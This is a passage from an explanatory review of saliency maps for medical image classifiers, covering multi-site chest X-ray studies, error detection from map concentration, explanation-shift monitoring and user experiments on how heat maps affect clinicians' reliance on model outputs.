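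Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hit rate averaged 29 percent lower than the radiologists' and was 66 percent lower for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, possibly because its grid has only 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell covers a square about 140 pixels wide.

A low hit rate can mean that the network used the wrong part of the image and the map shows this correctly, or that the network used the right part and the map is wrong. Saporta and colleagues conclude that it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell these cases apart. The map of Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse classifier, for example, would have counted as a miss even though it was faithful, because it highlighted the source tag instead of the horse.

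Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods against four criteria, and every method failed at least one. For collapsed lungs, the best method was XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels. It reached 0.224 on a measure of overlap with radiologists' outlines, compared with 0.404 for a network that had the advantage of being trained to draw such outlines. The more damaging comparison is with a single mask used for every patient, made by averaging all the outlines in the training and validation data. This mask scored 0.142, and only XRAI did significantly better. But XRAI failed a different criterion because its maps changed too little when random numbers replaced the weights of the model being explained.

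Two of the four criteria compare maps from separately trained networks and treat differences between them as a fault in the method. Such differences do not make the maps unfaithful, as with Wiegreffe and Pinter's two networks. The low similarity is more relevant to version (c), since it suggests that a saved map may not describe a retrained network.

Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) reported an early result in favour of the maps in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*. They tracked the eyes of five radiologists and compared the radiologists' gaze with Grad-CAM maps. On one of the measures, Grad-CAM matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's did. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but a map can resemble a radiologist's gaze even when the network's finding is wrong.

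### Two networks and three sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can reveal individual errors at a new hospital. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in Maryland. They then tested both networks on X-rays from other NIH patients, 720 X-rays from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each X-ray was checked for eight or twelve findings, which gave 303,768 decisions per network.

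A network flagged a finding when its probability *p* exceeded a threshold *t* tuned on NIH data. Between 47 and 66 percent of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so a good way to spot the wrong ones would be valuable. The simplest candidate is the confidence margin:

m = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

With a threshold of 0.2, a probability of 0.4 gives a margin of 0.98, and a probability of 0.21 gives only 0.06.

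The margin needs no map. To find out what maps add, Chapagai and colleagues measured anatomical enrichment, which is how strongly a map is concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of the map's total score inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

Suppose an image has 16 squares and the chest covers eight of them. If the map's values add up to 10 and those in the chest add up to 8, enrichment is the chest's share of the map total divided by its share of the image, or 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. An evenly spread map scores 1, and one entirely inside this chest scores 2. Dividing by the chest's share of the image corrects for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. If the chest filled three quarters of the image, an even map would have 75 percent of its total there even though it highlights no particular area.

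Before the analysis, they fixed three hypotheses:

- Maps of the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- Wrong flags have less concentrated maps than correct flags.
- At a new hospital, confidence and enrichment together detect errors better than confidence alone.

### What changed between the hospitals

The networks still ranked X-rays well at the new sites. DenseNet's average area under the curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the findings shared with Stanford. It rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on those shared with Hanoi, probably in part because the labels there were cleaner.

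The thresholds transferred much worse. Of Stanford's 121 X-rays with oedema (fluid in the lungs), DenseNet flagged one and the transformer flagged none, although DenseNet still ranked X-rays for oedema with an area under the curve of 0.83. A system that displays maps only next to its findings would have shown no oedema map for the cases it missed.

As in the earlier benchmarks, the maps located the disease less often than radiologists did. On 520 findings at Stanford, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5 percent with DenseNet and 38.1 percent with the transformer, compared with 88.8 percent for radiologists. Over all marked findings, DenseNet's hit rate was 48.7 percent at NIH, 54.1 percent at Stanford and 32.7 percent in Hanoi. These differences are hard to interpret because the sites also had different mixes of findings. DenseNet's hit rate was 96.4 percent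 at NIH for enlarged hearts, which are large and always in about the same place, but only 5.3 percent in Hanoi for thickening of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs.

The first hypothesis was partly right. DenseNet's maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and for four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. For enlarged hearts at Stanford, median enrichment fell from 1.94 to 1.71. The median for all findings pooled hardly changed at either site, however, because each hospital had a different mix of findings. The hypothesis did not hold for the transformer. Its maps' pooled enrichment rose by 0.20 at Stanford, and in Hanoi they became less concentrated for four findings and more concentrated for two.

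### Wrong flags with plausible maps

For the second hypothesis, Chapagai and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless signal. For the third, they fitted a rule on half of the NIH test patients using two confidence signals, the margin and how little the output changes when the X-ray is mirrored. They then fitted a hybrid version that added enrichment, and applied both versions unchanged to the other half of the NIH patients and to the new hospitals.

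| Network and site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Rule without enrichment | Rule with enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

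Enrichment was nearly useless except for DenseNet in Hanoi, where the margin still did better. Adding enrichment to the rule never helped noticeably, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

For flagged findings, enrichment had little to do with whether the flag was correct. It did add information, because it was almost uncorrelated with the margin, even though DenseNet's class activation map is a rearrangement of the class score. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence for the finding, which usually also lies in the chest. If a network misclassifies a harmless scar as a tumour, for example, the map highlights the lung, as it would for a real tumour.

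A hospital could review fewer false alarms by keeping only half of the flags. In Hanoi, 56.6 percent of all DenseNet flags were wrong, compared with 42.1 percent of the half with the largest margins and 50.3 percent of the half with the highest enrichment. At NIH, keeping the half with the highest enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

### Why the rule pointed the wrong way

The fitted rule estimates the log-odds that a flag is correct:

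log-odds = γ₀ + γ₁ m̂ + γ₂ ĝ + γ₃ Ê

Here m̂ is the margin, ĝ is the difference between the outputs for the X-ray and its mirror image, and Ê is the enrichment, each rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. At NIH, DenseNet's enrichment had a weight γ₃ of −0.071, so among flags with the same confidence signals, each additional standard deviation of enrichment lowered the estimated odds of a correct flag by about 7 percent.

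When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the rule on the Hanoi data, the weight on map concentration was +0.348, which raises the odds that a flag is correct by about 42 percent per standard deviation. For example, two Hanoi flags might have the same confidence signals, but the correct one has a map one standard deviation more concentrated than average and the wrong one has a map one standard deviation less concentrated. The Hanoi weight puts the correct flag ahead by 0.696 in log-odds, while the NIH weight puts it behind by 0.142, so the wrong flag looks more trustworthy. Misrankings like this lowered the detection score from 0.669 to 0.646.

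The reversal seen with Grad-CAM also appeared with LIME and SHAP. On smaller samples of DenseNet flags, enrichment computed from LIME was 0.496 at NIH and 0.600 in Hanoi, and enrichment computed from SHAP was 0.454 at NIH and 0.556 in Hanoi.

The mix of findings probably explains much of it. Suppose a network flags 100 enlarged hearts, all with an enrichment of 1.9, and 100 infiltrations (hazy areas in the lung), all with an enrichment of 1.4. Within either group, enrichment can't separate correct flags from wrong ones. At the first hospital, 40 of the heart flags and 60 of the infiltration flags are correct, so flags with higher enrichment are more often wrong and the detection score is 0.40. At the second, the maps look the same, but 60 heart flags and 40 infiltration flags are correct, so flags with higher enrichment are more often right and the score is 0.60.

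The real data fit this account fairly well. Enlarged hearts, whose maps are unusually concentrated, made up 3 percent of DenseNet's flags at NIH and 15 percent in Hanoi. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at each finding separately, the median detection score of DenseNet's enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, both close to chance. A separate rule for each finding would avoid the problem but would have almost no signal to use.

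Labels and image types may have contributed. The NIH labels come from software that read the radiology reports, so some apparent false alarms at NIH are probably real findings that the labels missed, and their maps would look like those of correct flags. All the Hanoi X-rays were taken from back to front, but more than a third of the NIH test images were taken from front to back. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) kept only back-to-front images in its comparison of four public collections because of this difference.

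The word "reversal" overstates the relation at NIH. DenseNet's enrichment alone scored 0.484 there, with a confidence interval that includes 0.5. The rule learned a small weight from this very weak relation, and the weight happened to have the wrong sign for Hanoi. Even with the weight refitted on Hanoi labels, enrichment changed the detection score by only +0.009, with an interval from −0.008 to +0.024.

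The second confidence signal, agreement between an X-ray and its mirror image, also transferred badly. In Hanoi it scored 0.489, slightly worse than chance, and the rule that included it did worse than the margin alone. Version (b) therefore applies to more than saliency maps. Any signal whose relation to errors depends on the hospital can make a transferred rule worse. The margin is safer because it was informative at all three sites.

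### Missed findings

Maps were better at revealing findings that the network had failed to flag. High enrichment suggested an error in these cases, because a missed finding often leaves concentrated evidence that falls just short of the threshold. In Hanoi, DenseNet's enrichment scored 0.221 for these decisions, which is equivalent to 0.779 when high enrichment is taken to predict error, but the margin alone scored 0.842.

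Adding enrichment to the rule fitted at NIH again gave almost no gain. Refitting the rule with local labels raised the detection score by 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet in Hanoi. These are the study's only clear gains from maps. They come from an exploratory analysis added later, and a hospital would have to label its own cases to obtain them. Chapagai and colleagues recommend using such labels first to adjust the thresholds and confidence scores. This is good advice at Stanford, where DenseNet missed 120 of 121 cases of oedema.

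### What the study leaves open

Enrichment measures plausibility. A map centred on the heart counts as concentrated even if the network has flagged a collapsed lung. If a network relies on a text marker at the edge of the image, a faithful map gets a low score. The study therefore can't show whether the maps became less faithful in Hanoi, which is version (a). The maps depended on what the networks had learned, because they changed almost completely when Chapagai and colleagues randomised the last layers.

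A rule based on enrichment should work best when a network's errors come from relying on areas outside the chest. Such errors may have been too rare to matter here, because fewer than 3 percent of DenseNet's flags had maps less concentrated than an even spread. The rule might more easily catch a network that relied heavily on tags or borders. Many more of the transformer's Grad-CAM maps fell below that level, but they agreed poorly with LIME and SHAP, so they may be a poor guide to which parts of the image the transformer used.

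The study also did not test raw attention, scaled attention or any other method designed for transformers. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) compared one such method with Grad-CAM. In its reader study, three radiologists looked for collapsed lungs and rated how useful the maps were. The reader study did not test whether a rule based on the maps can find errors at a new hospital.

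The X-rays from all three sites are old ones from public collections, and Stanford's collection goes back to 2002. The study compares hospitals and does not test ageing. It also uses only one trained network of each type. With a second DenseNet trained from another random seed, enrichment might have had a small positive weight at NIH, and the transferred rule might then have done slightly better in Hanoi instead of worse.

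Other work from 2026 broadly agrees, though most of it covers a single collection. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) examined 1,528 integrated-gradients maps from three networks, all on the Vietnamese collection. Even when a network named the wrong disease, its map highlighted real abnormalities more than chance would predict. A reviewer who saw an abnormal area highlighted could easily assume the diagnosis was right. Zain and colleagues conclude that overlap between a map and the radiologists' boxes is not evidence of a correct diagnosis.

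The most favourable recent result that Chapagai and colleagues cite comes from a 2026 preprint by Ademola and Bodhani, who combined explanation quality with confidence to decide when a case should go to a human. They reported marginal gains within one dataset. In another preprint, Mamun and colleagues found that the share of attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable at an external site while the model's probabilities became less reliable, so a hospital that monitored only the maps would have missed the problem.

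### Shifts in explanations as an alarm

Saliency maps might show that a model's inputs have changed even when they cannot identify a wrong finding. A monitor would compare the maps from many recent cases with those from the training period. This comparison needs no labels and does not require any single map to be a reliable sign of error.

*Explanation Shift* (2023) tested the idea with SHAP on artificial data. Two features were unrelated in the original data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data, but each feature on its own was distributed as before. With 50,000 samples from each set, tests on the SHAP values detected the change, while tests on the separate features did not.

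This is possible because a SHAP value can depend on several features at once. If a model multiplies two features that each average zero, and the baseline treats them as unrelated, each feature's SHAP value is half the product. That value averages 0 when the features are unrelated and 0.1 when their correlation is 0.2. Comparing the input correlations directly would also reveal the change, but hundreds of features have many combinations to check, and most changes would not affect the model.

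*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that two inputs with different predictions must also have different SHAP values, because the values add up to the prediction minus a constant. However, two inputs with the same prediction can have different SHAP values. In the paper's example, a model adds two features, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The distribution of predictions stays the same but the distribution of explanations changes, so monitoring the explanations detects a change that monitoring the predictions would miss.

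The correct answer in this example is still the sum of the two features, apart from noise, so the model is exactly as accurate as before and the alarm would be false. The alarm can also miss a real problem, because concept drift alone does not change the explanations. Neither this proof nor the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers raw attention weights.

The hospital data show that such an alarm would be hard to interpret. A monitor of DenseNet's average enrichment over all findings would have detected almost no change at either new site. Monitoring each finding separately would have detected less concentrated maps at both sites, yet DenseNet ranked X-rays less accurately at Stanford and more accurately in Hanoi. An alarm can be a reason for a hospital to label some local cases and measure the model's errors, but it can't show whether errors have increased.

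When a model's average prediction changes, *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to changes in the make-up of the population. The paper applies this method to a breast cancer model whose predicted rate of malignancy was 25 percentage points lower for later cases than for those reported in January 1989. Most of the difference came from a larger share of cases with low values for a single feature of the cell nucleus. The method works on tables of features and has no direct equivalent for X-rays. It also cannot show whether the lower rate was correct, which requires the later patients' diagnoses.

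## Experiments with people who use the maps

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a formula could use saliency maps to catch a classifier's errors. In practice, a person usually does this. A radiologist or factory inspector looks at the model's output and its map, then accepts or overrules the output. The map is useful if people decide better with it than with the output alone.

### Four measures of usefulness

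Researchers have measured the maps' usefulness in four ways. Agreement is how often a person's final answer matches the model's. Stated trust is how much people say they trust the model. Output prediction is how well they can predict the model's output for a given input. Joint accuracy is how often the person's final decision, made with the model's help, is correct.

A map can improve one of these without improving the others. Suppose a model reads 100 X-rays and gets 80 right, and a doctor answers yes or no for each.

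| | Output only | Output and map |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted, of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Agreement | 80% | 92% |
| Joint accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The map makes the doctor agree with the model more often, and she may well say she trusts it more, but she makes as many mistakes as before. This is why *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, lists over-reliance and under-reliance separately from agreement. How well people predict a model's outputs is another separate measure. Someone who knows that a model reports pneumonia in every patient over 80 can predict those outputs perfectly without knowing which patients have pneumonia.

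The comparison group matters as much as the measure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, counted 87 studies that compared people working alone with people helped by a model, and 76 reported positive results. Those results are evidence that the models help, but to learn what a map adds, researchers have to compare a model's output shown with a map to the same output shown without one.

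In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, 47 of which compared maps with no explanation. Of these 47, 55 percent reported a benefit, 30 percent reported harm and 70 percent reported no effect. The figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes, and Müller warns against reading much into them. She also found that maps usually helped with tasks about the model, such as predicting its output, only where the model was wrong, whereas they usually helped people classify images themselves only where the model was right.

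### Predicting the model's output

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results. Half the participants also saw relevance-propagation maps for those 12. Participants who saw the maps answered 60.7 percent correctly, compared with 55.1 percent for those who didn't. The difference was less than one photograph in 14 and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so always answering "yes" would have scored 71 percent, though participants couldn't know that.

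The published averages imply that nearly all of the gain came from the network's mistakes, which fits Müller's pattern:

| Network's result | Predicted correctly without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Animal correctly reported | 79% | 80% |
| Animal reported where there was none | 45% | 49% |
| Animal missed | 30% | 44% |

Even with maps, participants did worse than chance on the model's mistakes. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare types of result, so the breakdown is only suggestive.

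In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed participants a photograph of a bird and four Grad-CAM maps, one for each of four possible species, without naming the species. Participants had two separate tasks: to identify the species the network had chosen and to identify the correct one. Random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. About 50 people took part in each study.

When the network was right, participants identified its prediction 69.2 percent of the time and the correct species 71.2 percent of the time. When it was wrong, they identified its prediction 53.6 percent of the time but the correct species only 26.4 percent of the time. The maps gave participants information about what the network had predicted but almost none about whether the prediction was wrong.

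In *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), Akula and Zhu tested whether people can tell where a network will succeed or fail. They call this trust, but it is closer to predicting the network's output than to saying how much one trusts it. "Justified positive trust" is the share of correctly classified images on which a participant expected the network to be correct, and "justified negative trust" is the share of misclassified images on which the participant expected it to be wrong. They divided 180 psychology students into nine groups of about 20. Eight groups saw a bird classifier's predictions with one type of explanation, and the ninth saw only the predictions.

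The five groups with saliency maps did not differ significantly from the group without explanations. Two other kinds of explanation did significantly better than the maps. One scores the importance of concepts such as stripes, and the other describes how the image would have to change to get a different output. Students rated the maps between 1.5 and 2.1 out of 9 for usefulness, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the three alternatives.

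The experiment shows less than the paper's title suggests. Its "attention" explanations were class activation maps, Grad-CAM, LIME, relevance propagation and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. None of these methods uses attention weights. The paper reports no trust scores. With about 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The paper also assumes that the maps were faithful, without testing this.

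### Accepting wrong outputs

In a second task, Kim and colleagues showed participants one prediction at a time with its map and asked whether they believed the prediction. For birds explained with Grad-CAM, participants believed 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and 67.2 percent of the wrong ones. For everyday objects, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 percent. Participants still valued the explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percent more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses such as naming birds, and 10.9 percent more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving.

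Kim and colleagues attribute the high rate of belief to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks. But every participant saw explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the maps from any general expectation that a computer will be right.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, included a group without maps. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician reviewed descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. Without a model, the clinicians were 73.0 percent accurate.

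The clinicians then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. The table shows the change from 73.0 percent, in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2; the table's figures are rounded). The interval is consistent with a moderate benefit but not with a full recovery.

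The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. Its map highlighted the bones, where low density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. The map seems to have shown correctly that the model relied on something irrelevant, which should have been easy to notice, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

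Of the experiments in this section, the one by Jabbour and colleagues most resembles a model failing on unfamiliar data, because a model moved to another hospital can also repeat the same mistake. It is still indirect evidence about drift, because they built the bias in deliberately and each clinician saw only three biased cases, which left little chance to notice a pattern. Someone who used the same model every day might learn to distrust it, with or without maps.

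### The strongest positive result

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with people doing their normal kind of work, with hypotheses registered beforehand. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the second, 113 American radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw the model's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of faulty boards (or X-rays with lesions) that a person judged correctly and the share of faultless boards (or X-rays without lesions) that they judged correctly.

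| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount in both experiments, and the maps didn't slow anyone down. These results are much better evidence than a survey of opinions because the experiments measured joint accuracy and showed both groups the same scores.

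The radiologists' balanced accuracy rose with the maps because they raised fewer false alarms, about 10 instead of 14 on the 43 X-rays without lesions. They did not find more lesions. Senoner and colleagues attribute the gains to people following the model more when it was right and overruling it more when it was wrong. The factory workers did overrule more wrong predictions with maps than without, but the radiologists overruled fewer.

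Neither experiment provides much evidence about the model's errors. Its published accuracy implies that it misjudged only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. In either experiment, an unusually clear or misleading map for one of the five misjudged cases could have changed the result considerably.

The benefit also depends on how good the model is. If a radiologist follows 9.7 percentage points more of the correct predictions and overrules 6.9 points fewer of the wrong ones, and the model is right with probability *q*, accuracy changes by

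9.7 *q* − 6.9 (1 − *q*)

For a model that is right on 90 percent of X-rays, as this one was, the gain from the map is 8.0 points. At 60 percent the gain is 3.1 points, and below about 42 percent the map does harm. These figures are only a rough guide, because people might become more sceptical of a model that is often wrong. But a hospital can't assume that a benefit measured with an accurate model will stay the same if the model becomes less accurate on new patients.

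Other recent medical evidence is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 percent accurate alone, 87.7 percent with the model's prediction and 88.5 percent with a SmoothGrad map as well. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7 to 99.9 percent when Grad-CAM maps were added to 912 images. However, they always read the images without maps first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing each image twice. The six doctors in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* likewise read each X-ray alone and then again with the software's heat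 map, so any change in their readings could have come from the map, the second look or the software's finding.

Clinicians often like the maps. The 2026 review also covers a survey of 97 clinicians who rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust. Doctors interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* found heat maps useful for locating single abnormalities. Both studies report opinions, and neither shows that the maps improved doctors' decisions.

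### Why a map can mislead

A saliency map shows which parts of an image were important to the model, but not which of their features the model responded to. Alqaraawi and colleagues show a photograph of a train in which the map highlights the lines below the carriages. A viewer might infer that the network recognises trains by their rails. That may be true, but the same highlight would also fit a network that responds to any set of parallel edges.

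People who see saliency maps seem to focus readily on parts of the object. When Alqaraawi and colleagues asked what the network was sensitive to, parts of the animal such as ears and legs made up 83.9 percent of the features named by participants with maps and 54.6 percent of those named by participants without. Participants with maps mentioned colour or background less often. Contrast or lighting can also affect a network's output, but a map can't easily highlight a property of the whole image, and it can't highlight something that is absent. When the network missed a cat, the map usually showed very little, so participants had to guess what was lacking.

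Alqaraawi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake reviews with a model's help. Highlighting words raised people's trust in the model's predictions even when the words were chosen at random. According to earlier work summarised in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), most people who see a flawed explanation next to a correct output try to reconcile the two rather than start to doubt the output.

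Müller found the same tendency with images. People tend to infer that the model is right when a map highlights an informative area. In one study she cites, maps led even medical experts to see disease in normal images. In the hospital data of Chapagai and colleagues, maps were usually centred on the chest for false alarms as well as for correct findings, so a normal-looking map was not a good reason to trust the output.

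### Trained users and better displays

Defenders of the maps can argue that most of these experiments tested the wrong people. At least 62 percent of the studies in Müller's review used laypeople, and only 9 percent used experts in the subject of the images. Someone who knows what a lung lesion looks like and has learned to read heat maps might use them better than a layperson.

Expertise in the subject has not made a clear difference so far. Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with online workers who had no factory experience, and the maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. Clinicians were misled by the biased model despite their training, and neurosurgeons gained almost nothing from the maps.

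These experiments hardly test whether training people to read maps would help. Akula and Zhu measured how eight people improved over repeated sessions. Those with maps improved less than those without explanations, but eight people are far too few to settle the question. Jabbour, quoted in the University of Michigan article, says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A short course might well have helped in the case of the highlighted bones.

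The case for better displays is a little stronger. Müller found 25 studies that compared plain saliency maps with extended versions or other kinds of explanation, and the plain maps did worse in 76 percent of them. However, about half of the publications in her review ran their user study to evaluate a new technique, which gives researchers a reason to want the plain map to do worse. Overall, the choice of saliency method and how the map was drawn had surprisingly little effect.

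Whether the user can check the output may matter more. Müller cites Fok and Weld's suggestion that explanations help only to the extent that people can use them to verify a prediction. In the factory, the map highlighted places where a board differed from a faultless one, so a worker could look there and see that a component was missing. A heat map over a lung can direct a radiologist to a small lesion in the same way. It helps less when the highlighted area is hard to interpret or the disease is spread across the image.

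*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise argues that different tasks may need different kinds of support, and that researchers should measure whether people recover from a model's errors as well as how much they trust it. In its first experiment, participants see the prediction and the explanation in separate stages, to isolate the effect of each. A trial of training for clinicians could use the same design, provided it included enough wrong outputs, some of them with plausible maps. Training might teach a clinician to reject a pneumonia finding when the map highlights the bones, but not help her spot a false alarm when the map is centred on the lungs.
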